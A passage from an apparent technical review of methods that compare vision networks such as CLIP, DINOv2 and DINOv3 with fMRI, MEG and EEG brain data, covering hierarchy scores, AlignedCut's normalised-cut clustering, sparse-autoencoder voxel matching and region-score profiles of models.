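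The experiment also measures forgetting indirectly. A drop in brain score means that the features have become less useful for predicting responses to everyday photographs. Forgetting usually means a drop in performance on the original task, such as CLIP's ability to match images with captions, which the experiment didn't test. The changes didn't obviously harm performance on the new task. After fine-tuning, DINOv2 classified 94.6% of the satellite images correctly, compared with 93.6% for MAE and 95.4% for CLIP.

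### Is there a hierarchy to match?

The slope treats the cortex as a sequence of regions, each one step above the last. Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) had already used this idea to grade networks in *Brain hierarchy score*. They compared 29 convolutional networks with the brain activity of three people who had viewed 1,250 photographs. For each unit in a network, they found which of five areas (V1, V2, V3, V4 or higher visual cortex) predicted it best. They then calculated the rank correlation between each unit's layer and the position of its best area. They did the same in the other direction, finding the best layer for each voxel, and averaged the two correlations.

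Networks that classified images more accurately had lower brain hierarchy scores, with a correlation of −0.73 between the score and ImageNet accuracy. AlexNet, which was 57% accurate, scored 0.42, while a 152-layer ResNet that was 78% accurate scored 0.14. When the researchers used one person's brain in place of the network to predict another's, the score was 0.59, which they treated as an upper limit.

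Nonaka and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers unchanged. Late layers can then contain information similar to that in early visual cortex. Vision transformers also have skip connections around every step, so a similar effect could explain why late layers of DINOv2 predict V1 well. The brain hierarchy score uses ranks, so it doesn't depend on how much of the network the regions span. A network like the largest DINOv2 might therefore do better on it than on the hierarchy slope.

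The two studies also disagree about ImageNet classifiers. Nonaka and colleagues found that the final layer of convolutional networks, which contains a score for each label, clearly corresponded to higher visual cortex. FactorTopy placed the last transformer layer of its classifier, which comes just before the label scores, at mid-level. The layers aren't equivalent, but the disagreement is another reason to doubt that classification itself is a mid-level task.

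A deeper problem is that a network may not need a hierarchy to predict the brain. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks from scratch to predict NSD responses in V1 to V4. One network had a single chain of layers for all four areas, while the other had four branches, one per area, with nothing shared between them. The prediction for each voxel could draw on any layer.

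The two networks predicted the brain about equally well. In V1 to V3 each was better for roughly half the voxels, and in V4 the separate branches were better for 68%. The branches had more adjustable weights in total, but neither design had a clear advantage when the researchers equalised this. To find out whether the networks were hierarchical, they distinguished three meanings of the word:

- In a *compositional* hierarchy, later areas need more processing steps than earlier ones. The single chain had one. The share of explained variance that only its lower layers could supply fell from about 60% in V1 to 30% in V4. In the separate branches it was about 75% in V1 to V3 and over 90% in V4, so a few layers were enough for every area.
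- In an *entailment* hierarchy, the features for a later area include those for an earlier one. The researchers took the part of the network trained for one area and tested how well it could predict another. On an index where 1 is a strict hierarchy of this kind and 0 is none, the single chain scored 0.9 and the separate branches 0.3.
- In an *integration* hierarchy, later areas combine information from larger parts of the image. Both networks had one.

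The order in which a single-chain network's layers map onto the cortex may therefore come from its design. In a convolutional network, later layers cover more of the image, so they are a natural match for cortical areas with large receptive fields. Their features are also more complex because the layers are deeper, whether or not that complexity is needed to fit the brain data. This explanation applies less directly to transformers, where attention can combine distant parts of the image from the first layer.

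St-Yves and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions about anatomy. Deleting the V1 branch of their branched network would leave the other three branches untouched, while losing V1 in a real brain would silence V2 to V4. Their experiment also stops at V4, so it can't show whether face and body regions need more processing steps. Even their best models explained at most 78% of the explainable variance in an area, so the missing part could still depend on a hierarchy. But the experiment does undermine the inference that a network whose layers match the order of the areas processes images the way the brain does.

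The ordering disappears under a different test. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, fed brain activity into VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. They fitted a linear map from a brain region's activity to the values of one layer, replaced that layer's values with the mapped activity, and let the remaining layers produce a label. If V1 corresponds to an early layer, its activity should work best when fed into that layer. In two human fMRI datasets, activity from every region, including V1, worked best when fed into a late layer. In recordings from monkeys, the same was true of V4 and inferior temporal cortex.

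Sexton and Love explain this with feedback. Most of the activity in an early area reflects simple image features, but a small part may carry information about the object that later areas send back. In the monkey recordings, overall firing in V4 at first predicted later firing in inferior temporal cortex. For the part of the activity that helped the network name the object, inferior temporal cortex initially predicted later activity in V4.

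Sexton and Love found evidence against the worry that noisy brain data can't drive an early layer because errors grow as they pass through the rest of the network. Later layers tended to remove added noise, and early layers worked well when the input to the fitted map was the image itself. However, fMRI records V1 far more coarsely than an early layer represents an image, which could still favour late layers. When Sexton and Love analysed the monkey data in the usual way, by how well layers and regions predict each other, the familiar order returned. Which layer "corresponds" to V1 therefore depends on whether the comparison is based on most of V1's activity or on the part that identifies objects. FactorTopy makes the first kind of comparison, and its slope is best read as a description of where a network keeps certain kinds of information.

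### Varying one thing at a time

FactorTopy compared already trained networks that differed in several ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch to vary model size, training length and image type separately. They compared the networks with NSD and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four other people. MEG measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity many times a second.

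Three scores compare each network with the brain. The encoding score is the average correlation between predicted and measured responses. The spatial score is the correlation between a region's distance from V1 in millimetres and the depth of the layer that predicts it best. The temporal score measures whether later layers best predict later brain activity. The largest network, with 7 billion parameters, had a spatial score of 0.38. The paper's main text gives its temporal score as 0.96 and a figure caption gives 0.84, so the exact value is unclear, but both are high.

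With the same training images and number of steps, the encoding score rose with model size, from 0.096 for the smallest version, with 21 million parameters, to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. The gain was mostly in higher regions, including parts of prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The spatial and temporal scores also rose with size, though less regularly.

The temporal score reached half of its final value after about 0.7% of training, the encoding score after 2% and the spatial score after 4%. Regions further from V1 also took longer, with a correlation of 0.91 between distance and time.

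*Type of image.* Three networks of the same size were each trained on 10 million images: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope pictures of cells. All three improved with training, but the one trained on everyday photographs scored highest on all three measures. Its advantage held even in V1, so it isn't limited to regions that respond to people or familiar objects. The people in the scanner also viewed everyday photographs, which Raugel and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured the network trained on similar pictures.

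The size result appears to contradict the DINOv2 slopes, which fell as the networks grew. Part of the difference may come from the measures. A correlation can be high when the regions are in the right order, even if they all match a narrow range of layers, whereas a narrow range lowers the hierarchy slope. The spatial score also covers 15 regions extending to prefrontal cortex, while the slope stops at the EBA. In addition, DINOv2's smaller versions were trained to imitate larger ones, unlike the DINOv3 networks in the size comparison. Calculating both measures for the same networks would show how much of the contradiction is real, but nobody has done this yet. For now, the DINOv3 study is the better evidence on the effect of size alone, and it suggests that size doesn't make a network less brain-like.

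The spatial score uses distance from V1 as a rough stand-in for a region's place in the hierarchy, a limitation Raugel and colleagues acknowledge. When they replaced distance with an established map that runs from sensory areas to areas that combine many kinds of information, the final score was 0.13 instead of about 0.4. The score with this map still rose during training, from −0.32, so training clearly changes the order of the layers, but the final order agrees only weakly with the map's hierarchy.

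Raugel and colleagues also tested seven other networks, including CLIP, MAE, an ImageNet classifier and two convolutional networks. After training, all had broadly similar scores on all three measures. This is less encouraging for telling models apart than the range of slopes from FactorTopy. It suggests that most trained networks share the broad order from early to late and differ in how they distribute it over their layers.

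### Layers and the first half-second

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It has much poorer spatial detail than fMRI but can separate responses that are a few milliseconds apart. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) used EEG to compare six convolutional networks and two transformers, layer by layer. Ten people had viewed 16,540 images for fitting the prediction models and 200 for testing them, seeing each test image 80 times. The researchers compressed each layer's features to 3,000 numbers and used these to predict the signal at 17 electrodes towards the back of the head.

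In every network, the best single layer was in the early or middle part. For AlexNet it was the second pooling layer, with a correlation of 0.654, and for DINOv2 it was the second of twelve blocks, with 0.660. The score is the highest correlation at any moment, and the signal is easiest to predict about 110 milliseconds after the image appears, when activity at the back of the head mostly reflects early visual processing. The result therefore doesn't mean that late layers are unlike the brain. FactorTopy, by contrast, made almost no use of the first half of DINOv2.

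The choice of tokens could explain some of that contrast. Baghel and colleagues fitted each transformer with the class token alone, with the average of the patch tokens, with both, and with the class token plus every separate patch token. With all layers combined, CLIP scored 0.476 with the class token alone and 0.640 with every patch included, while DINOv2 scored 0.477 and 0.656. FactorTopy's choice of tokens is in between, because it reads patch features at one location per voxel.

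The two kinds of network differed most clearly in their late layers, where the correlation weakened in convolutional networks but persisted in transformers, especially more than 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. Baghel and colleagues attribute this more to architecture than to the training objective. Two ResNet-50 networks, one trained with labels and one without, scored 0.670 and 0.673. A transformer CLIP had a lower peak score than a convolutional CLIP but predicted the later part of the response better.

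FactorTopy, by contrast, found large effects of training, but its hierarchy slopes cover only transformers, so they can't show whether architecture matters too. The EEG result is based on one pair of networks for each factor, and the late layers weren't equivalent. Some of the convolutional networks end in a list of label scores or a single summary vector, while the transformer blocks still contain a vector for every patch. Baghel and colleagues also cite a larger fMRI comparison in which training objective and training images mattered more than architecture.

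Adding the separate patch tokens raised CLIP's score by 0.164, while the scores of the eight networks differed by at most 0.037 when each used its best choice of tokens. A comparison that used the class token for transformers and full feature grids for convolutional networks would therefore mostly measure the effect of that choice of features.

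## Converting different networks' features into one brain-based feature space

FactorTopy's maps show which layer of a network best fits each part of the cortex, but not whether CLIP and DINOv2 have the same feature for, say, the shape of a dog. AlignedCut, a later method from the same team, addresses this by converting the features into one shared space. A patch from layer 5 of CLIP and a patch from layer 8 of MAE then have coordinates on the same axes, so a clustering algorithm can group them together.

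### Thirty-six layers and one readout

Yang and colleagues used all twelve layers of the base-size versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. They took the output of the attention step from each layer, without the features that a transformer carries over from earlier layers. The brain responses came from one NSD participant.

For a given image, layer i has a table of features Vᵢ, with a row per token and a column per channel. Each layer has its own matrix Wᵢ, which converts these features into a shared set of channels:

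V′ᵢ = VᵢWᵢ

The method averages the shared channels over all 36 layers and all tokens, leaving one vector per image. A single readout, with weights β and constants ε, then turns this vector into a predicted response for every voxel:

ŷ = mean over tokens[(1/36) Σᵢ V′ᵢ] β + ε

Training adjusts the 36 matrices and the readout together to reduce the average absolute difference between predicted and measured responses. Small penalties also keep the shared channels centred on zero and reduce duplication among them.

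The channels line up because every layer uses the same readout. For example, if shared channel 5 has large weights for voxels in the face-selective FFA, training pushes information that helps predict those voxels into channel 5, or into channels with similar weights, whichever network that information comes from.

After training, the same matrices place every token in the brain's space:

Bᵢ = VᵢWᵢβ

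Each token now has one number per voxel, so researchers can describe a patch as, for example, raising the predicted response in the FFA and lowering it in the scene-selective PPA. Bᵢ omits the constants ε, so zero roughly corresponds to a voxel's typical response and a negative number to a weaker one.

In AlignedCut, Bᵢ is only layer i's contribution to a joint prediction, and adding a fourth network to the average could change the contributions of the other three. Fitting a separate encoding model for each network would instead give a full prediction from each one.

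### Grouping patches by similarity

To find groups, AlignedCut uses normalised cut, a clustering method that Jianbo Shi, one of its authors, introduced with Jitendra Malik in 2000. It treats every patch as a point in a network of links, where stronger links join more similar patches, and looks for the best place to cut. The similarity of patches i and j is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(cos(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ) − 1)

If the cosine is 0.9 between two patches of a dog or two patches of grass, and −0.2 between a dog patch and a grass patch, the similarities are 0.90 and 0.30, respectively. Each patch has a similarity of 1 with itself.

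The penalty for a cut is the sum of two ratios, one for each side. Each ratio is the total similarity across the cut divided by the total similarity of that side's patches to all patches. Each patch here has a total similarity of 1 + 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 2.5.

| Cut | Similarity across the cut | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both dog patches from both grass patches | 1.2 | 1.2/5 + 1.2/5 = 0.48 |
| One dog patch from the other three | 1.5 | 1.5/2.5 + 1.5/7.5 = 0.80 |
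| One of each from one of each | 2.4 | 2.4/5 + 2.4/5 = 0.96 |

The cut between dog and grass has the lowest score. *What is Normalized Cut?*, in the documentation for Yang's clustering software ncut-pytorch, explains that dividing by the totals keeps the groups roughly balanced. Without the division, the lowest-scoring cut often separates a single unusual patch from the rest.

Trying every cut is impossible with many patches, so the method solves an eigenvector problem instead:

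(D^−½ A D^−½) X = XΛ

D is a diagonal matrix of the patches' total similarities, X contains the eigenvectors and Λ their eigenvalues. In the example, the first eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1), which doesn't separate the patches. The second is (1, 1, −1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.52, and its signs separate the dog from the grass. Further eigenvectors give finer divisions when there are more patches. AlignedCut keeps 20 eigenvectors and compresses them to three numbers per patch with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours close together. These numbers set the patch's amounts of red, green and blue, so similar patches get similar colours in every layer of every network.

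The full eigenvector problem was too large to solve directly. With 1,000 ImageNet images, 197 tokens per image and 36 layers, there were about 7.1 million tokens, and the table of similarities between them would have had 50 trillion entries, or about 200 terabytes. Yang and colleagues solved the problem for a sample of 50,000 tokens, then gave each remaining token a weighted average of the coordinates of its 100 most similar tokens in the sample. The usual form of this approximation, the Nyström method, also makes the eigenvectors exactly perpendicular, and leaving out that step avoids most of the computation. The clustering took ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

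This shortcut favours common concepts. If a concept has only 20 tokens in the sample, the 100 neighbours of each token must include at least 80 from other concepts. The weights can't correct much of this, because the formula for A never gives a similarity below 0.14. Rare concepts may therefore blend into larger ones.

### A term that preserves the groups

Fitting to brain responses alone made the groups worse at picking out objects. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing how patches group together:

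L = ‖X_b X_bᵀ − X_a X_aᵀ‖

X_b and X_a contain the top six eigenvectors for 100 randomly chosen patches, before and after the mapping. Each product is a table showing how strongly each pair of patches belongs together. Rotating the eigenvectors doesn't change the table, so the penalty applies only to changes in the grouping. Pairs that were dissimilar before the mapping get more weight, because a false link between two separate groups disturbs the clustering more than an extra link within a group.

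| Weight of the penalty | R² in V1 | R² in V4 | R² in the EBA | R² overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.155 | 0.166 | 0.296 | 0.188 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.294 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.181 | 0.295 | 0.196 |

The penalty also slightly improved the brain predictions, although it uses no brain data. The gain was in V1 and V4, while the score in the body-selective EBA hardly changed. Presumably the constraint reduced overfitting.

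Even with the penalty, segmentation was slightly worse after the mapping than before. The object boundaries in AlignedCut's pictures therefore come from the networks' own features, and the brain data didn't sharpen them. The mapping makes the groups comparable between networks and gives them coordinates in named regions.

### Objects first, then kinds of object

In the coloured images, foreground objects of every kind shared one colour in layer 5 of CLIP, layer 6 of DINOv2 and layer 8 of MAE. (The paper's figures number the layers from 0 to 11.) By layer 9 of CLIP, different kinds of object had different colours. Before layer 3, the colours in CLIP and DINOv2 were the same whatever the image showed.

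To measure this, Yang and colleagues tested each CLIP layer on two sets of photographs with human-drawn outlines. One set marks only foreground and background, and the other marks 20 object categories. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area that either covers, averaged over classes. The foreground-background score reached about 0.6 at layer 4 and stayed there until layer 10. The 20-category score was only about 0.2 at layer 4 and peaked at about 0.5 in layers 9 and 10.

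These scores overstate what the clustering achieves by itself. The test uses the human labels to calculate an average position for each class, then assigns each patch to the class with the nearest average. It also tries ten thresholds for "background" in every layer and keeps the best. The scores measure how well the eigenvectors could separate the classes given the right labels, and an algorithm without labels might draw different boundaries.

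The two scores also have different baselines. If half of all pixels were background, labeling every pixel as background would score 0.25 on the two-class test and about 0.02 on the category test. A category score of 0.2 at layer 4 therefore means some category information is already present. The order is still informative, since foreground separation stops improving at layer 4 while category separation improves for another five layers. The test covered only CLIP.

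In the brain-based space, foreground patches raised the predictions in V1 to V4 and the FFA and lowered them in the PPA and the occipital place area. Background patches had the opposite effect. The patterns were similar in all three networks, though the clustering gave the foreground a different shade in MAE than in the other two.

The reversal adds little evidence, because it follows from centring the features on zero. If a quarter of patches are foreground and they raise the V1 prediction by 0.3 on average, the remaining patches must lower it by 0.1 on average for the overall average to be zero. The evidence comes from the foreground pattern and its similarity across networks.

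That pattern also shows that a region's name may be a poor guide to what a feature represents. Cosine similarity to a single reference patch on a person was enough to pick out sharks, dogs, cats and rabbits. A high FFA coordinate here seems to mean something like "part of an object", so it would be wrong to call it a face feature.

### From one layer to the next

Yang and colleagues also followed patches between layers. They reduced the eigenvectors to two dimensions, circled five groups of patches in CLIP's layer 3 (A0 to A4) and five in layer 4 (B0 to B4), and counted how many patches went from each layer 3 group to each layer 4 group.

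| From layer 3 to layer 4 | Foreground patches | Background patches |
|---|---|---|
| A0 to B0 | 28% | 4% |
| A1 to B0 | 44% | 16% |
| A2 to B0 | 23% | 6% |
| A3 to B3 | 11% | 57% |
| A4 to B4 | 6% | 36% |

Foreground patches from three groups tended to move to B0, while background patches from the other two tended to move to B3 or B4. DINOv2 showed a similar split one layer later. The segmentation scores also indicate the separation at layer 4.

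The percentages leave out many patches. Depending on the starting group, 47% to 80% of foreground patches and 31% to 71% of background patches ended outside all five circles. The circles are also drawn on a t-SNE plot, where distances between groups aren't reliable.

AlignedCut uses only the output of the attention step, so each point on a path represents what attention adds to a patch in that layer. The patch's full features also include everything it already had. A jump from A1 to B0 therefore means that attention started to add a different kind of information, not that the patch lost what it had before.

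### Similarity created by the fit

Features from different networks were nearly at right angles before the mapping and much more similar after it. The low similarity before the mapping doesn't show that the networks differed, because the order of channels is arbitrary and the cosine between unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically has a magnitude of only 0.04.

Fitting a shared space can also raise the cosines between different networks' features even if the networks have nothing in common. If the mapped features varied mainly along ten directions, the cosine between two unrelated features would typically be 0.32 in magnitude. A more useful test is whether two networks' features are closer together for matching patches than for patches of different things.

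The shared readout also increases similarity. Every layer's output must be a combination of the same voxel patterns in β, and training corrects every layer using the same prediction error, so layers that can predict the same voxels tend to move towards the same patterns. Some increase in similarity between CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE is therefore built into the method.

The joint fit can also hide real similarity. Suppose two layers both contain the same face signal f, and a voxel responds exactly as f. The prediction is the average of their contributions, af and bf, so any a and b that add up to 2 will fit perfectly. The layers look identical if a = b = 1 but opposite if a = 3 and b = −1, even though their information and the prediction are the same in both cases. Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme split, but the prediction error alone doesn't rule it out. The size and sign of one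 layer's coordinates therefore depend partly on the other layers in the average.

Similar problems arise in model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer. If the combined network works, researchers usually conclude that the two networks have compatible features. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that the trained layer can exploit cues that neither network used before, so success may not show that the networks were alike. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that joining two large vision models consistently improved on its baselines and takes this as a sign that the models have complementary knowledge. The success of a trained map can therefore reflect differences between networks as well as similarities.

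AlignedCut's joint prediction has the same ambiguity. A high R² could mean that each of the three networks predicts the response on its own, or that each predicts a different part of it. Fitting each network separately and comparing their predictions on new images would distinguish the two cases.

### Reading single patches from whole-image averages

AlignedCut fits brain responses using averages over the whole image, but it interprets individual patches. Many different sets of patch values can give the same average.

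Suppose tennis photographs evoke an EBA response of 0.6, and players cover 20% of the patches and the court 60%. The fit could assign 3 to each player patch and 0 to the rest, or 1 to each court patch and 0 to the rest. Both solutions average 0.6, but with the second, a map of the EBA coordinate would highlight the court instead of the players. Photographs of people in other places help to rule out the second solution, but some things, such as trains and tracks, nearly always appear together.

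*Brain Mapping with Dense Features* addresses this problem with BrainSAIL, a method for finding the part of an image that drives a brain region. Before applying the voxel models, BrainSAIL puts whole-image and patch features into the same space and cleans up the patch features by checking which parts stay consistent when the image is randomly altered. AlignedCut has no equivalent step, and its penalty preserves similarities between patches but doesn't determine which patches should raise a voxel's prediction.

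Averaging also discards much information about location. A V1 voxel responds to a small part of the picture, but a high V1 coordinate in AlignedCut roughly indicates the kind of detail that tends to raise V1 responses, wherever it appears. Removing the choice of location from FactorTopy more than halved its R² in the lower part of V1, which suggests the loss is considerable.

Some category concepts in CLIP's layer 9 are hard to interpret. Patches of ducks and geese lowered the predictions in later visual regions, snakes and turtles raised them in early regions and the FFA, and dogs lowered them in early regions. A negative value may mean only a below-average response. NSD's photographs often contain people, so a duck could evoke some response in the body and face regions and still fall below those regions' average. But the negative value could also come from the split between layers, or from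 scenery that usually surrounds ducks.

Researchers could use existing data to test these explanations against each other. NSD includes photographs of birds, so they could check whether the same person's later regions responded less to those photographs than to the average one. They could then map only the patches that cover the bird, with models fitted to one layer at a time, and see whether the value was still negative. Until someone does this, the foreground pattern is better supported than the profile of any one category, because it is an average over many images and appears in three networks.

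### What a control would settle

Yang and colleagues report no run with shuffled brain responses or with a target other than the brain, so it isn't clear which results depend on the brain data. Three controls would help to answer this:

- *Shuffled responses.* Researchers could randomly reassign the brain responses to images and fit everything again. This keeps the voxels' correlations with one another but breaks their connection to what the person saw. Any similarity between networks that remained would come from the readout, the penalties or the shape of the response data.
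- *A target from another network.* They could replace the voxels with random mixtures of a fourth network's features, as suggested earlier, with the same number of dimensions and a similar amount of noise. This would show whether the same groups appear without a brain.
- *Untrained networks.* They could map networks with random weights to the real responses. If these ended up as similar to each other as trained networks do, the similarity wouldn't be evidence of concepts learned in training.

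*Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), which concerns decoding what people see from brain activity, has the only shuffled control in closely related work. It associates artificial neurons with 27 object categories and compares the resulting category profiles for brain-based and image-based features. On training images, the best two versions had average cosines of 0.814 and 0.812, and every version scored above a baseline with shuffled neurons. This control shows that it matters which neuron is matched to which category, but it can't show how much similarity a fit to the brain creates, because the brain responses stayed matched to their images. The versions also ranked differently when the paper compared the paired features directly, so features can agree closely without having the most similar category profiles.

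ncut-pytorch, a later tool from the AlignedCut team, gives some evidence about the second control. Its *Feature Alignment* describes a way to align networks without brain data. The method replaces each patch's features with a list of its similarities to a fixed set of patches, so 100 patches give a 100-by-100 table for any network, however many channels it has. It also adjusts the scale for each network so that the average similarity is the same across networks.

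This would align models A and B from the earlier edge-and-face example. All the distances between images in A are 1.41 times those in B, so the two tables would be identical after rescaling. In the documentation's example, hair, eyes and noses have matching colours in SAM and DINOv3 after the conversion, although the original features looked different. One example without a score is weak evidence, but it suggests that brain responses aren't needed to find groups that two networks share. The tool doesn't provide names for the groups, whereas AlignedCut gets names from the voxels' known regions.

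The team's more recent work has moved further from comparing models. *Vibe Spaces for Creatively Connecting and Expressing Visual Concepts* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses normalised-cut coordinates to find a path between two images and blend them through a shared attribute, such as shape for a map and a chicken.

### Matching sparse features to voxels

*SAEs-BrainMap*, which Ziming Mao presented at the ICML conference in 2026, takes a different approach. It doesn't train a map from features to voxels, so it avoids some of the problems of a joint fit. Instead it uses sparse autoencoders to break a network's features into candidate concepts, and then looks for the candidate that behaves most like each voxel. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, describe the procedure in an earlier version of the work:

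1. They train a sparse autoencoder on each layer of six networks, using ImageNet images and no brain data. The input is the class token, or the average patch token for SAM. Each autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the layer has channels, which makes 12,288 for a layer of 768.
2. They show the networks the images that each NSD participant viewed, and standardise both the features and the voxel responses.
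3. They calculate the cosine between every feature and every voxel across images. Because both have an average of zero, this is the same as their correlation.
4. They assign the most similar feature to each voxel, and colour the voxel by the layer whose best feature is most similar to it.

The highest similarity for any voxel was 0.76, but the average over voxels and people was 0.243 when each voxel could use any of the six networks. The table gives the averages for each network and for ordinary encoding models that the team fitted for comparison.

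| Network | Best single feature | Fitted encoding model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, transformer | 0.233 | 0.275 |
| CLIP, convolutional | 0.231 | 0.190 |
| MAE | 0.225 | 0.223 |
| DINOv2 | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| ImageNet classifier | 0.207 | 0.259 |
| SAM | 0.198 | 0.242 |

Choosing the best of so many features inflates the similarity, but probably not by much. If a voxel responded at random to 9,000 images, its correlation with the best of the roughly 147,000 features in a twelve-layer transformer would be about 0.05. Chance therefore can't explain most of the observed similarity.

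The fitted encoding models are a less reliable reference. Mao and colleagues compare the features before setting negative values to zero, so each feature is a weighted sum of the layer's channels. A fitted encoding model can use any weighted sum of the same channels, including that one, so a well-fitted one shouldn't do worse on the same images. For the convolutional CLIP, the fitted model did worse by 0.04, perhaps because of overfitting or different test images. The comparison also doesn't test the sparse code itself, because without the zeroing step, a feature that would normally be zero for most images can still contribute to the similarity.

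The features chosen this way often match what is known about the brain regions. In the last layer of the transformer version of CLIP, the features most similar to the FFA, EBA, retrosplenial cortex, visual word form area and a food region were most active for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food, respectively. The last layers of MAE and SAM had no clear counterparts for bodies, scenes or words, and the chosen features responded to simpler patterns. A brain-based reference is meant to describe such differences between models in terms people can understand.

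The later version checks the match more systematically. It takes the 100 features that correlate most with each region and uses CLIP with text prompts to judge whether their top images fit the region's known function. This check isn't independent when the network under study is CLIP itself. The conference slides for *SAEs-BrainMap* cautiously describe the method as "a possible way" to trace how concepts such as faces and places emerge from layer to layer.

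The earlier version makes a stronger claim about hierarchy. It reports slopes between 0.87 for SAM and 0.94 for CLIP, and concludes that all the networks process information in an order much like the brain's. FactorTopy's slopes for networks of this size were between 0.15 and 0.50. The two ranges aren't comparable, because Mao and colleagues calculate their slopes as the cosine between the voxels' layer numbers and a list with 0 for V1 to V4 and 1 for the higher regions.

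This cosine is high even without a hierarchy. If every voxel had the same best layer, it would be the square root of the share of voxels in higher regions, which is 0.71 for a share of one half and 0.87 for three quarters. The slopes therefore can't support the conclusion without a baseline. The layer maps also depend on the method. Their similarity to FactorTopy's maps was about 0.7 for CLIP and the ImageNet classifier but only 0.22 for MAE and SAM.

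The similarities are also too low for a voxel to link features from different networks reliably. Suppose a CLIP feature and a DINOv2 feature are both the best match for the same FFA voxel, each with a correlation of 0.24. Their correlation with each other could be anything from −0.88 to 1. Noise in the voxel partly explains the low similarities, but dividing by the typical noise ceiling of 0.60 raises each one only to 0.40, and the two features could still have a correlation as low as −0.68. If two features correlate equally with a voxel, that correlation must be above 0.71 to guarantee that they correlate positively with each other.

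Using many voxels at once gives a steadier comparison. For each pair of layers from the two CLIP networks, Mao and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of voxels that best matched each layer. The pattern resembled the one from CKA, which compares the networks' features directly. This agreement supports the voxel-based comparison, although CKA produced a similar pattern without brain data. When a voxel suggests that two individual features match, researchers could check by correlating those features directly over a large set of new images.

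## Describing a whole model by its scores across brain regions

Researchers score a network in every region of the cortex and use the scores as its coordinates, so the whole model becomes one point. These region profiles use the same kind of data as matching two networks feature by feature through single voxels, but more coarsely. Voxel matching is unreliable because each match depends on one weak correlation.

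### Networks trained on twenty-one visual tasks

An early version of this idea, *Neural Taskonomy* (Wang, Tarr and Wehbe, 2019), used voxels instead of regions. Its networks came from Taskonomy, a project that had trained a separate network for each of about 25 visual tasks on photographs of indoor scenes. Some tasks concern the flat image, such as finding edges or removing noise. Others concern three-dimensional layout, such as estimating the distance to each surface, and a few are semantic, such as naming objects or scenes. The networks had the same training images and basic design, so the differences between them come mainly from the task.

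The brain responses came from BOLD5000, in which people viewed photographs ten seconds apart and judged how much they liked each one. Wang and colleagues used three people's responses to 4,916 images. They excluded four tasks that need several images at once, leaving 21 networks. From each network they took a layer of 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 numbers and used ridge regression to predict responses in about 55,000 voxels. A voxel's score was the correlation between predicted and measured responses on held-out images, or zero if the correlation wasn't statistically significant. The similarity of two tasks was the cosine between their networks' lists of voxel scores.

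The object and scene classifiers predicted best in all the regions tested. Networks trained on 3D tasks did much better than those trained on 2D tasks in scene-selective regions, but not clearly better or worse in early visual areas. All scores were low, partly because each response came from a single showing. Even predicting one person's responses from the other two people's gave an average correlation across voxels of only 0.09 to 0.11.

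The similarities between tasks were nevertheless very consistent across people, and the tables of similarities from any two people had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.96. Wang and colleagues turned each table into a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar tasks, and the 2D, 3D and semantic tasks formed roughly separate branches. The original Taskonomy project had found a similar tree by measuring transfer learning, or how well features learned for one task help with another.

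The researchers compared the two trees by eye. Reviewers of an earlier draft, whose comments are in NeurIPS's *Neural Taskonomy* (2019), called such trees brittle and asked for a significance test of the match. One reviewer also objected that the results support a conclusion about the networks but not about the brain. Two networks with similar features will help with similar tasks and predict similar voxels, whether or not the brain organises vision by task.

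This objection weakens a theory of the brain much more than it weakens a reference space, which is meant to describe networks. It does raise the question of what the brain data added. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) compared the features of Taskonomy networks directly, without brain data, and also found a meaningful relation with transfer learning. The brain data isn't needed to form the groups here either, but it does show where in the cortex each group predicts well.

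A later study made that part of the result more convincing. The Taskonomy networks had learned from indoor scenes and did worse on BOLD5000's outdoor photographs, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this affected the networks' scores. *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* (Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) instead used responses from 16 people who had viewed indoor scenes, and compared 18 of the networks with the brain using RSA. Networks for 2D tasks best matched early visual areas, those for 3D tasks best matched dorsal regions, and semantic ones best matched ventral regions and some dorsal ones. In nine of the 15 regions with reliable enough data, the best three networks together explained over 60% of the variance a model could be expected to explain.

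### What the distance between two profiles measures

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine. The four made-up models below have scores in V1 and in two face-selective regions, the FFA and the OFA.

| Model | V1 | FFA | OFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| S | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

P's scores are three times as high as Q's in every region, but the cosine distance between them is 0 because the profiles have the same shape. This is useful for comparing what models are relatively good at, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the models are equally informative about the brain. Researchers who report cosine distances should therefore also report each model's average score.

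Compared with P, R is weak only on faces and S only on whatever V1 responds to. If the profile included only V1 and the FFA, both models would be 0.11 from P. The OFA also responds to faces, so including it counts faces twice, and R is then 0.13 from P while S is 0.07.

The three regions aren't independent axes, because the FFA and OFA scores are equal in all four models. In real data, two regions' scores are rarely identical but often similar, so 200 regions may provide far fewer than 200 independent measurements. Researchers can reduce this double counting by averaging the scores of related regions, or by rescaling the axes according to how strongly the scores vary together across models.

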